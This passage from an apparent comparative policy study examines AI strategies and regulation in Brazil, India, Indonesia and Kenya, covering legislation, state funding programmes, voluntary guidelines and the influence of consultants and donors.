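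The bill also copies the LGPD's ceiling on fines and relies on the same authority. According to a Senado Federal transcript, the chairman told the commission's final session that one of the jurists, Danilo Doneda, had helped draft the LGPD.

When the Chamber passed its list of principles in September 2021, the LGPD was already in force and the European Commission had published its proposed AI Act five months earlier, yet the deputies did not write a chapter on rights. The main difference a year later was who wrote the text. Pacheco had given the job to jurists, several of them data protection specialists, and they started with the subject they knew best.

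The courts helped make that choice look natural. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked an order requiring telephone companies to give customers' data to the national statistics agency, and recognised data protection as a fundamental right. Congress added the right to the constitution in February 2022, a week before Pacheco created the commission that wrote the bill. A judge chaired the commission. The courts also regulate AI directly in one area, election campaigns, where the electoral court has its own rules.

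In its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights organisations, argued that without regulation AI would perpetuate structural discrimination, including "racist and colonial perspectives". This concern is more specific than the appeals to fairness in most AI strategies. Gomes thanked the coalition for its contribution, but he also thanked the banking federation, and the coalition could not save Article 31. The coalition probably did more to keep rights on the agenda than to decide the final wording.

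### Europe's influence

Critics noticed the European model early. RedeGN, a regional news site, described the jurists' text as strongly inspired by the EU's AI Act. Its tiers, list of banned uses and special treatment of general-purpose models all resemble the Act's, and two European Commission officials had addressed the jurists in person. These similarities and the direct contact are better evidence of borrowing than similar wording alone. Palhares and Villela (2023) point out in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal* that the jurists also used recommendations from the OECD.

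The rights are harder to classify as foreign or Brazilian. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, which makes companies check high-risk systems before sale and gives individuals only a few rights. The Brazilian bill puts individual rights before the risk tiers and goes further on payment for copyrighted works. But the LGPD was modelled partly on European data protection law, and Brazilian lawyers had worked with these ideas for years by 2022. The rights that the bill seems to add to the AI Act are therefore partly adapted from European data protection law.

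Risk tiers are a frame in Entman's sense because they define dangerous uses as the problem and duties for particular systems as the remedy. This frame suits harms that someone can trace to a decision, such as a recruitment program unfairly rejecting an applicant. It is less useful for addressing dependence on a few foreign developers, the central problem in Lula's AI plan. A hospital's AI system could meet every requirement in the bill and still stop working if an American company withdrew the model it relies on.

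The imported frame can still suit Brazil, because Brazilians also face biased software and unexplained refusals, and the Senate changed the European model where local groups pushed hard enough. The greater difficulty is that the model keeps changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems, so deputies who want to follow Europe have to decide which version to follow.

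## India: national missions and voluntary guidelines

Unlike Brazil's Senate, the Indian government put public money into chips, AI models and training, and relied on existing laws and voluntary guidelines to deal with the risks. Officials said both choices would help development, arguing that AI could bring medical expertise, farming advice and better teaching to people who had little access to them. In mid-2026, however, they began to argue that India might need a separate AI law.

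### "AI for All"

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote India's first AI strategy after the finance minister asked for a national programme in his 2018 budget speech. The *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* appeared that June under the slogan "AI for All". It is a discussion paper that deliberately leaves most costs and deadlines to later consultation. South Africa's commissioners read it as a strategy led by social goals. They summarised its aim as technology leadership for inclusive growth, which they took from the heading of the strategy's introduction.

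The choice of sectors supports their reading. NITI Aayog picked healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and transport because it thought private companies would invest too little in them to meet society's needs. The consultancy McKinsey had placed agriculture in the bottom third of 19 sectors by the value AI could add. NITI Aayog took this as a reason for the state to step in, since farming employed about half of India's workers. It left out banking and manufacturing, where companies were already adopting AI, so India's first AI strategy did not prioritise the sector that Industry 4.0 is about.

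NITI Aayog planned, for example, to use AI to ease a shortage of cancer pathologists. India had more than a million new cancer cases a year and barely 2,000 pathologists with experience of the disease. Hospitals would scan their slides and experts would label the images, so that developers could train software to help ordinary pathologists diagnose cancer. NITI Aayog also reports that yields rose by 10% to 30% in a Microsoft project that texted sowing advice to more than 3,000 farmers. But it describes no comparison with similar farmers who received no texts, so good weather could explain some of the gain.

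### A test bed for other countries

NITI Aayog also wanted India to become an "AI Garage" for 40% of the world, where companies would develop products for poorer countries. It argued that India shares problems with these countries, such as too few doctors and low crop yields, so a product that solves one of them in India, at a price Indians can afford, should also sell in Africa and South-East Asia. India could then lead in applying AI without leading in research. This mattered because researchers had told NITI Aayog that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious AI research. NITI Aayog wrote of a "late-movers' advantage", in which India would adapt foreign technology and skip a stage of development while it built up its own laboratories.

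The argument works better for some products than for others. Software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays could probably move from India to Kenya with modest changes, but sowing advice depends on local soil, rainfall and language, and would need new data in each country.

A test bed also exposes local people to a product's early faults. NITI Aayog described India as a "playground" for companies from around the world, and its ideas on liability would have protected those companies. It preferred a negligence test to strict liability, which would let a patient claim compensation for a faulty diagnosis without proving that the developer had been careless. It also proposed "safe harbours" to limit the liability of developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test and monitor their products. These rules would give companies a reason to test, but a patient harmed by software that failed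 despite everyone's care would get no compensation.

### The language of revolution

In the strategy, NITI Aayog argues much as Schwab does. It suggests that AI may be the largest technological revolution of our lifetimes, says the world is on the cusp of an "exponential age", and warns that countries that wait a few years are unlikely to catch up. But it does not use the phrase "fourth industrial revolution" in the text, and it mentions Industry 4.0 only in an appendix on other countries.

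Indian politicians did use the label "fourth industrial revolution". In October 2018, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the World Economic Forum's Indian centre with a speech about the four revolutions. He said that India was not independent during the first two and was struggling as a newly independent country during the third, but would make an astonishing contribution to the fourth. South Africa's commissioners told a similar story about their country two years later.

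NITI Aayog is unusually open about who helped it. It thanks Accenture for a "special contribution" and uses Accenture's forecast that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to India's annual growth by 2035. It also credits the American chip designer Nvidia for its description of AIRAWAT, a proposed national AI supercomputer that has since been built. Nvidia therefore helped describe what the state should buy while standing to sell the chips for it. This does not show that Nvidia created the demand, since Indian researchers would have needed computing power anyway.

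### The IndiaAI Mission

The strategy had no budget of its own. The main funding came in March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that covers computing, models, datasets, applications, skills, start-up finance and safety. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). That is about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.25 billion at the time. Computing received about 44% of it.

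Private data centre companies bid to supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, so the state does not buy most of the chips itself. Researchers and start-ups apply for time on them through a government portal, and the mission pays part of the bill. A university group can therefore train a model without buying hardware that may be out of date in a few years.

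The table below combines figures from a summary by the government's press office, PIB (*India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026), and two reports by the news agency ANI (*IndiaAI Mission*, 2026, and *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026).

| Area | Progress | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than 38,000 GPUs available, against a target of 100,000 | February |
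| Computing time | 9.3 million GPU hours approved for 237 projects | August |
| Models | 20 proposals selected for support | August |
| Data | More than 9,500 datasets on AIKosh, the mission's data platform | February |
| Applications | 62 prototypes and 20 solutions in use | August |
| Skills | Support for 500 doctoral, 5,000 postgraduate and 8,000 undergraduate students | February |
| Training labs | 27 established, the same number as in February | July |

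The number of chips is impressive, but the amount of approved computing time is much less so. If all 38,000 GPUs ran at once, they would use up the 9.3 million approved hours in about ten days. That total may leave out the teams building large models, which need far more computing than a typical project. Even so, the number of chips is a poor measure of how much work Indian researchers have done with them. Business Standard reported in October that the suppliers were likely to offer capacity to foreign companies too. That could help pay for the chips, but it might leave less for Indian users when demand is high.

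The mission has produced working models. In July, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament about two models from the start-up Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), as well as a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that the mission released two more in early November. Later that month the ministry launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech generator that the developer trained from scratch in India, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Good speech models in Indian languages could be especially useful to people who cannot read well, a group that foreign developers have less commercial reason to serve.

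Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) lists Sarvam among the major Indian projects that still depend on Nvidia's American chips. The government may nevertheless ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). An air force that followed this advice would avoid the risk of an American company withdrawing its model, but it would have to accept a less capable one. It would still need American chips, as would Brazil's planned supercomputer.

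### Digital public infrastructure

India's approach to AI draws heavily on its earlier digital public infrastructure, the shared, state-backed digital systems that public services and private companies can both build on. Aadhaar gives residents an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers of different banks send each other money within seconds, through whichever app they like. DigiLocker stores official documents. The state or a state-backed body runs the common system and sets its standards, and companies compete to offer services on top of it.

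The IndiaAI Mission applies the same idea to AI, with shared chips and data that start-ups can use to build products. This gives the state a larger role than NITI Aayog proposed in 2018. At that time, NITI Aayog doubted that the government was equipped to build marketplaces for data and AI models, and mostly wanted private companies to run them. The success of Aadhaar and UPI probably made officials more confident.

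These systems also give AI developers a way to reach hundreds of millions of people. A farmer might one day phone a government service, ask about a subsidy in her own language, prove who she is through Aadhaar and receive the money through UPI. A country without such systems could buy the same language model but couldn't pay her this way.

Mistakes would reach people just as easily. If 100 million people received a benefit through one system and a fraud-detection model wrongly flagged one in every thousand, 100,000 people could lose their payments. They would need a quick way to reach an official who could overrule the model, but the government acknowledges that users often lack an effective way to complain.

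Officials also want to build some of the rules into the technology, which they call a "techno-legal" approach. For example, a video generator might mark everything it makes as artificial. This can work without an inspector checking each video, but only if the developer cooperates. People making deceptive deepfakes can also choose software that leaves no mark.

### From permission to guidelines

The government briefly took a much stricter approach in March 2024. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Start-up founders and investors objected, and a minister soon said that the advisory did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement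 but still required platforms to label such models. The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission between the two advisories.

The ministry (MeitY) then published its voluntary *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, had worked on them since July. According to the news report *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), the guidelines take a "hands-off approach" and differ a good deal from a draft that another group released for consultation in January.

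The guidelines have seven principles: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third, which is the most distinctive, puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", all else being equal.

Ravindran's committee developed the principles from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, according to *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing by the law firm JSA. The committee therefore drew on the work of a domestic regulator, whereas Brazil's jurists had looked to Europe. A central bank can inspect and fine banks, which gives its principles some force, but no comparable supervisor oversees a start-up that sells software to schools.

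The committee recommended an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise the group, and a national database of AI incidents. NITI Aayog had suggested something similar to the database in 2018, noting that airlines became safe partly because investigators studied every accident. Although one of the guidelines' principles favours innovation, the committee's list of risks includes loss of control over AI systems as well as everyday risks such as deepfakes, bias and cyberattacks. To address loss of control, the committee wanted mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

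### The AI Safety Institute

In January 2025, the government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and other research bodies. The Press Information Bureau lists its tasks as conducting research, drafting standards, developing methods and benchmarks for testing AI systems, working with foreign bodies, and giving technical advice to regulators and industry. The institute could design a test of whether a medical chatbot gives equally safe answers in Hindi and Tamil. The listed tasks do not include the power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails such a test.

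Ravindran's committee asked the government to give the institute "adequate resources". The mission's original budget had set aside only about ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the total, for safe and trusted AI. Testing the most capable models costs more than writing guidelines because it takes computing power and well-paid specialists. That sum would pay for little testing unless the institute could also use the mission's chips.

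### Rules on synthetic media

The clearest binding rules on AI came in February 2026, when the government amended its rules for online platforms. The amended rules, described in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), define AI-generated and synthetic content as material that looks real or authentic, and exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as Instagram and X must remove this content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The government has also proposed labels that would stay visible as long as an artificial video or image is on screen.

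A three-hour takedown deadline could make a real difference to someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. It also leaves platforms little time to question an order, so a cautious company might remove political satire that it could have defended. The duties fall mainly on the platforms that carry the content and do little to make developers test their models before release.

### The argument over a general law

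The government argued that India could manage without a general AI law because many existing laws already applied. It reviewed data protection, consumer protection, competition, employment, copyright and criminal law, among others, and concluded that they could address many of the risks. For example, someone who clones a voice to steal money is still committing fraud, and a bank that uses AI still answers to the central bank. The committee wanted to find the gaps first and amend particular laws where necessary. It also worried that a detailed law would quickly become outdated.

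A law that applies in principle may still be hard to use. Much of the evidence comes from the government itself, whose Press Information Bureau (PIB) concedes that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable, that companies need "meaningful pressure to comply", and that it is unclear how to divide liability among developers, deployers and users. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may not know that a machine was involved, and may be unable to show how it reached its decision. Brazil's bill would give that person a right to an explanation, whereas India's guidelines offer a principle that systems should be understandable.

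Some of the omissions go back to 2018. The Centre for Internet and Society's *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* criticised the strategy for paying too little attention to privacy and ethics in consumer services, and for leaving out disabled people's access to technology. It also raised concerns that the strategy ignored defence, although India was chairing United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that year.

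Officials became more open to a separate AI law in 2026. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes, but the time had probably come to consider separate legislation. In October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days that would cover safety, a "human-first" approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause "huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express, 2026, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*). On 23 October he said the risks of AI now warranted a law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*).

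The guidelines already allowed for new laws in the long term, so the change is less abrupt than it looks. But officials had expected to set up institutions, publish standards and run trials first, and the minister called for a law less than a year after the guidelines came out.

### Development under another name

In February 2026, days before New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, India's Press Information Bureau called AI "the defining force of the Fifth Industrial Revolution", without explaining when the fourth had ended. Two months later, South Africa's draft policy still placed AI at the core of the fourth. The label means little if two governments can give the same technology different numbers in the same year and neither number affects what they propose.

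The development framing did more, because it gave NITI Aayog a reason to choose farming over banking. The National Development Plan similarly gave South Africa's commissioners a test that Schwab's book lacks. India's framing also has roots in Aadhaar, which the state launched for its own purposes several years before the book appeared.

But in Entman's terms it changed the diagnosis more than the remedy. NITI Aayog saw the main problem as a shortage of doctors, teachers and good advice, whereas a 4IR strategy might have started with the country's lateness. It still recommended adopting AI faster and still warned about falling behind. That remedy does not always follow from the problem. A district with no pathologist might benefit from diagnostic software, but it might benefit more from a pathologist, and NITI Aayog did not compare the two.

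The development framing replaced most of the 4IR vocabulary and some of its priorities, but kept the assumption that adoption should come first. Since 2024, worry about dependence on foreign models has added a third framing. It explains the spending on Indian models better than the 4IR or development framing does, because a hospital that only wanted to treat more patients could rent a foreign model.

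## Indonesia and Kenya: AI plans written with outside advisers

NITI Aayog thanked Accenture and Nvidia for their help but wrote India's strategy itself. Outsiders were more closely involved in Indonesia's and Kenya's plans. The consultancy A.T. Kearney supplied much of the analysis behind Indonesia's 2018 industrial plan, and the European Union and Germany paid for Kenya's 2025 AI strategy. An Indonesian state agency wrote the country's separate AI strategy, which gives some idea of what officials produce without such help.

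### Making Indonesia 4.0

President Joko Widodo launched Making Indonesia 4.0 in April 2018. The Jakarta Post (2019) credits his industry minister, Airlangga Hartarto, with turning Schwab's ideas into the plan, which made "Industry 4.0" a popular phrase in Indonesia. The plan's content draws more on the German programme than on Schwab. It aims to digitise factories, and AI is only one of its technologies, along with robots, sensors and 3D printing, according to Oxford Business Group's *Economic Update* (2018).

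In a presentation, Indonesia's Ministry of Industry (2019) plotted industries on a chart by potential impact and feasibility, then picked five. The five employed about 60% of manufacturing workers and produced about 65% of manufactured exports. The ministry credits A.T. Kearney, an American firm, as a source for the chart, alongside the World Bank and Indonesia's statistics agency. It also credits itself and the firm for the plan's ten national priorities. These include producing more raw materials at home (half of petrochemicals were imported), drawing up a single map of industrial zones and offering tax breaks to companies that adopt new technology.

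In slides that the carmakers' association Gaikindo (2019) published, A.T. Kearney's name also appears under the plan to make Indonesia a regional hub for car exports by 2030. In another presentation, Indonesia's Ministry of Industry (2019) used the firm's analysis of what held carmakers back, such as imported materials and high transport costs.

These credits are good evidence that A.T. Kearney influenced both the diagnosis and the choice of industries. They don't show whether the minister overruled the firm on anything, and it is unclear who paid it or how much. A.T. Kearney had also worked with the World Economic Forum on a January 2018 report that graded countries on their readiness for future manufacturing, so it was helping to grade governments and also advising one of them on how to improve.

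### Targets and results

The figures below, from The Jakarta Post (2018), show how the five industries performed in the year before the launch. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year.

| Industry | Growth in 2017 | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Food and beverages | 9.23% | 6.14% |
| Chemicals | 4.53% | 1.74% |
| Textiles and clothing | 3.70% | 1.11% |
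| Cars | 3.68% | 1.82% |
| Electronics | 2.79% | 1.86% |

The ministry expected the plan to raise national growth from about 5% a year to between 6% and 7%. It also expected that by 2030 manufacturing would make up 21% to 26% of GDP and the country would have 7 million to 19 million new jobs (The Jakarta Post, 2018). The minister told Oxford Business Group that Indonesia would also double its productivity and become one of the world's ten largest economies (*Airlangga Hartarto, Minister of Industry*).

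The growth target looks far too high for the five industries chosen. They produced about 12.7% of GDP in 2017 and grew by about 6.4% on average, weighted by size. To add one percentage point to national growth on their own, they would have had to grow by about 14% a year. The required rate would be somewhat lower because their growth would also raise output at their suppliers, but adding two points would still have taken extraordinarily fast growth.

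Indonesia did not see such a boom. Growth stayed near 5% in 2018 and 2019, turned negative in the pandemic year of 2020, and was back at about 5% from 2022 to 2024. Manufacturing's share of GDP fell from about 20% in 2018 to about 19% in 2024. The pandemic explains the bad years, but it doesn't explain why growth only returned to its old rate afterwards.

Other targets are harder to judge. Indonesia had the sixteenth-largest economy in 2018, but it was already in the top ten after adjusting for its lower prices. The Jakarta Post reported the research target as 2% of the state budget, while a ministry official quoted by Just Style, a clothing trade publication, gave it as 2% of GDP, which is six or seven times as much. Indonesia spent about 0.3% of GDP on research in 2020, so it was near the first target and far from the second. The highest figure in the jobs forecast was nearly three times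 the lowest.

The government did act on the roadmap's tax priority. In 2019 it let companies deduct up to 300% of their research costs and up to 200% of their training costs from taxable income. It later added pharmaceuticals and medical devices to the roadmap's list of industries. But the fastest growth in recent years has been in metal processing, which was not on the list. That industry expanded after the government banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, which forced companies to process the ore in Indonesia. The export ban seems to have changed Indonesian industry more than the roadmap did.

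It is also difficult to credit any result to one plan. Krisna's *Industrial Development Targets According to Industrial Policy* describes several layers of plans at the industry ministry, from general laws down to medium-term targets.

### Indonesia's AI strategy and its missing regulations

In August 2020 BPPT, Indonesia's state agency for applied technology, published a national AI strategy that runs from 2020 to 2045, the centenary of the country's independence. Its priorities were health, education and research, food security, public administration, and transport and cities. It also set out work on ethics, skills, data and research. BPPT had coordinated the drafting, but the strategy had no legal force, and the government merged BPPT into a new national research agency a year after publication.

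The communications ministry then took over much of the work. In December 2023 it issued a circular on AI ethics, which advised companies but carried no penalties. In August 2025 it published a draft roadmap and draft ethics guidelines for comment. The roadmap proposed a state AI fund for 2027 to 2029. The government planned to give both documents legal force through presidential regulations, which do not require a vote in parliament.

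Officials were still preparing the roadmap and ethics rules a year later. In June 2026, Harian Jogja's *Regulasi AI Disiapkan, Pemerintah Dorong Produktivitas Digital RI* (2026) described the coming regulation as a way to raise productivity. Both the roadmap and the rules were still in preparation in July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and on 20 October, according to *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (Wicaksono, 2026). The president had apparently signed neither by early December, so neither was in force.

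Officials have meanwhile talked often about control, in two senses. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, was talking about sovereignty when she said she wanted the development of AI to remain under Indonesia's control, as Wicaksono reports. In November President Prabowo Subianto told a summit in Manila that people must use AI safely and keep it under human control (Putra, 2026, *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia*). A country could achieve either kind of control without the other, since an Indonesian-built model could still act against its users' wishes and a well-supervised American one could become unavailable.

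Parliament may act separately. Its commission for defence and communications proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) reports. The commission proposed it because Indonesia lagged behind its neighbours in regulating AI, according to Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. The fear of falling behind, which in 2018 had been a reason to modernise factories faster, was now a reason to regulate AI.

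### Who wrote Kenya's strategy

Kenya began with a mostly local effort. In early 2018 the government appointed a taskforce on AI and distributed ledgers (shared digital records such as blockchain), led by Bitange Ndemo, a University of Nairobi academic and former senior civil servant. The taskforce reported in July 2019. According to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), it wanted regulation to support innovation and competition while protecting consumers, market integrity, financial stability and human life. Most of these are goals a financial regulator might set, and they suit blockchain better than AI.

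No AI law followed, but in 2022 Kenya's ten-year digital plan called for a national AI strategy, which the government launched in March 2025. The European Union and the German development ministry (BMZ) paid for the strategy through GIZ, the German development agency. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network that promotes the use of data in development, ran the project. The government also thanked British and Canadian aid bodies for their support.

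An annex to the strategy names the people involved, which makes Kenya's process much easier to examine than Indonesia's.

| Group | Members | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 7 | Three from the Global Partnership; four from a Kenyan university, research centres and a technology network |
| Working group | 24 | Four from GIZ, three from the ICT ministry, two from the phone company Safaricom, one from Microsoft, one from the Tony Blair Institute, and 13 others |
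| Steering committee | 8 | Seven from the ICT ministry, one from GIZ |

Although outside money helped fund the document, its lead consultant, Timothy Waema, was a professor at the University of Nairobi. GIZ had more seats than the ministry in the working group, but the ministry dominated the committee above it. No trade union appears in any of the three groups.

The drafters also mapped the strategy's stakeholders. They put donors, including GIZ, the EU and the American aid agency USAID, among those who "must be involved". They listed citizens with banks and manufacturers as "customers", to be "involved periodically", and planned only to keep the data protection and competition authorities informed. This fits poorly with the strategy's claim to centre on the Kenyan citizen, but the map shows only planned engagement. In practice, citizens attended town halls, and people in 17 of Kenya's 47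 counties answered an online survey.

### Pillars, money and the hub ambition

Kenya's strategy has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Four "enablers" support them: governance, skills, investment, and ethics and inclusion. The strategy places AI "at the forefront of the Fourth Industrial Revolution", but it uses the phrase to explain the choice of AI over other technologies and barely returns to it. It devotes much more space to development and to control over Kenya's data.

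Kenya's strategy aims mainly for the country to lead Africa in AI research and become a net exporter of AI products. The International Science Council (2026), which represents scientific organisations, also treats regional leadership as the strategy's primary aim. Kenya was the sixteenth African country with such a strategy, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Two CIPIT staff worked on the national strategy. The strategy summarises Rwanda's policy, so its drafters knew that Rwanda had a similar ambition. The German agency GIZ helped with both documents, and so supported two countries that each planned to lead the continent.

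Kenya's advantages include geothermal power, experience with mobile money and many young software developers. But only about 41% of the population used the internet in early 2024, and the drafters report a "huge shortage" of advanced AI specialists. They count the presence of Microsoft, Google and other foreign companies as a strength, but such companies can leave, and Microsoft closed its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi in October 2026.

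Kenya's strategy lists dozens of flagship projects but has no costed budget. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, puts the cost at Sh152 billion (about $1.18 billion) and reports that the government has not fully worked out how to pay for it. One project is to build a national AI chip factory within five years. Modern chip factories usually cost several billion dollars, so the factory could cost more than the newspaper's estimate for the whole strategy. A donor with tight control over the text would probably have cut the factory.

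Donors paid for the plan and some of the research around it, but they did not promise to carry it out. The plan proposes creating an AI fund from the national research budget and attracting private investors. It also acknowledges that Kenyan AI depends heavily on money from foreign organisations and companies, which "may limit the sustainability and autonomy" of local projects.

### Data colonialism, jobs and the large platforms

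The drafters name problems that South Africa's commissioners mostly left out in 2020. They report widespread concern about "data colonialism", meaning that foreign companies collect data in poorer countries and keep most of the profit. In response, they propose tighter rules on storing data in Kenya, controls on access to data about Kenyans, and three large data centres within five years. These would give Kenya more control over where its data goes, but the country would still depend on foreign chips, as Brazil and India do.

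Kenya's AI plan warns that automation could cause widespread job losses in manufacturing, farming and services. People at the town halls asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers displaced by AI. The plan's project list includes a review of employment law and extensive training, but no such system. The plan also notes that many Kenyans remain stuck in entry-level work such as data annotation.

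People the drafters interviewed complained that large technology companies had "disproportionate influence" and were cornering opportunities that smaller firms needed. This is the plainest statement about corporate power in any of the five countries' main AI strategies, but the remedy is weak. The drafters want the state to buy more from local firms, which would help, but they propose no competition measures against the large companies and instead plan more partnerships with them, including one to fight disinformation.

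Kenya's wish for investment is a more likely reason for this gap than the influence of European donors, since the EU regulates the same companies strictly at home. The strategy describes a $1 billion promise by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 as proof of the government's support for AI. A ministry that wants a company's investment has a reason not to threaten that company, whoever pays for the strategy.

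Kenya's AI plan covers safety mainly by listing harms from deployed systems, such as cyberattacks, deepfakes, bias and surveillance. The drafters propose a national AI risk and safety institute, although Kenya already belongs to the international network of such institutes. They also recommend safety audits and mandatory ethical assessments for AI in public services. These proposals are not binding until the government adopts rules that require them.

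### The AI bill

Kenya's Senate received an AI bill in 2026, sponsored by nominated senator Karen Nyamu rather than the ICT ministry. The bill partly follows the EU's AI Act, setting four risk tiers and placing most duties on high-risk uses in areas such as finance and healthcare, according to Capital FM Kenya's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026).

An AI Commissioner would register and audit systems and investigate complaints. A separate authority would set standards and let start-ups test products under supervision, and a committee would advise the government on new risks. Offenders could face fines of up to Sh5 million (about $39,000) or a share of annual turnover, and up to two years in prison for offences such as making harmful deepfakes.

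Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October because it thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi has some sympathy with this concern, since most Kenyan AI firms are start-ups that adapt free software and have no legal departments. As with Brazil's bill, the fines would hurt small local firms far more than large foreign developers. This was a good reason to change the penalties but a weaker one to drop the whole bill, because the senators could have exempted small firms or tied fines more closely to revenue.

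By December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed and that legislation wait for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). The 2025 strategy proposes a similar order, with a policy first, then "soft" regulation and trials, and an AI Act once the industry matures. The strategy may not have caused the committee's decision, but it gave opponents of early regulation a respectable plan to cite. Kimaiyo reports in *Kenya moves towards AI policy* that the country was moving towards a national AI policy, but it had not yet completed that first step.

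Until it does, Kenyans rely mainly on the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers some automated decisions, and on cybercrime law, which the government was also tightening (Ngugi, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, 2026). The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which is sympathetic to the strategy, presents the lack of responsive regulation chiefly as an obstacle to adopting AI, though a person wrongly refused by a lending app might see it as a lack of protection.

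### What the outside help changed

| | Making Indonesia 4.0 (2018) | Indonesia's AI strategy (2020) | Kenya's AI strategy (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters | Industry ministry, with A.T. Kearney's analysis | BPPT, a state agency | Mostly Kenyan experts, with the ICT ministry and GIZ |
| Who paid | Unclear | The Indonesian state | The EU and Germany |
| Main problems | Imported materials, confused zoning, costly transport | Weak skills, data and research; ethics | Job losses, data extraction, bias, disinformation, foreign dependence |
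| Money for carrying it out | Tax deductions | State AI fund proposed in the later roadmap | No costed budget |
| Binding AI rules by December 2026 | None | None; presidential regulations still in preparation | None; AI bill stalled |

The case for outside help is strongest in Kenya. The ministry had few AI specialists, and donors including the EU and Germany paid Kenyan experts to interview officials, hold town halls and draft a long document. The resulting strategy names more risks than Indonesia's industrial plan and reports interviewees' criticism that the donors were poorly coordinated. The German deputy ambassador praised the strategy as a global example of inclusive policymaking in BMZ's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, but this praise also reflects well on BMZ, the German ministry that funded the strategy.

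Although outside experts helped with it, the published strategy has placeholder Latin on its chapter pages and, in a table, a leftover instruction to "expand this definition". Nobody seems to have read the final text closely. The same seems true in South Africa, where officials made a far more damaging mistake with their references.

The evidence that advisers set the agenda is less direct. GIZ, whose FAIR Forward programme promotes access to training data and ethical AI policy, had a representative on the steering committee for Kenya's strategy. Open datasets and ethics are both prominent in that strategy. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes it as part of a trend in which emerging markets adapt global norms of AI governance to local conditions. In Indonesia, A.T. Kearney's chart favoured large existing industries, and the five chosen did not include nickel processing, which later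 grew fastest.

But the comparison with Indonesia's AI strategy weakens this argument. BPPT chose health, education, food and public services without a European donor, and Kenya's drafters chose almost the same sectors. NITI Aayog had made similar choices in India. Ministries in countries with too few doctors and many small farmers can identify health and agriculture as priorities without a consultant. Kenyan developers also had their own reasons for wanting better local data, so the overlap with GIZ's programme could reflect a shared interest. Earlier drafts that showed GIZ adding or removing a proposal would be much stronger evidence.

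Outside advisers probably have more influence over which questions governments can study at all. More than a year after Kenya's strategy came out, for example, Britain's government funded a study of the country's data for AI by Udwadia (2026) of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. Kenya gains research that it might not otherwise have, but a foreign government and an industry group decide whether it gets done. Outside support can also end, as it did when USAID, which Kenya's drafters had listed among the partners who must be involved, ceased operations about three months after the strategy's launch.

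## Does the framing crowd out AI safety?

The framing crowds out AI safety if describing AI as a revolution the country might miss leads a government to devote less attention, money or law to preventing harm than it otherwise would. This is plausible because, if the problem is lateness, every safety test adds delay, and officials who ask for one seem to be holding the country back.

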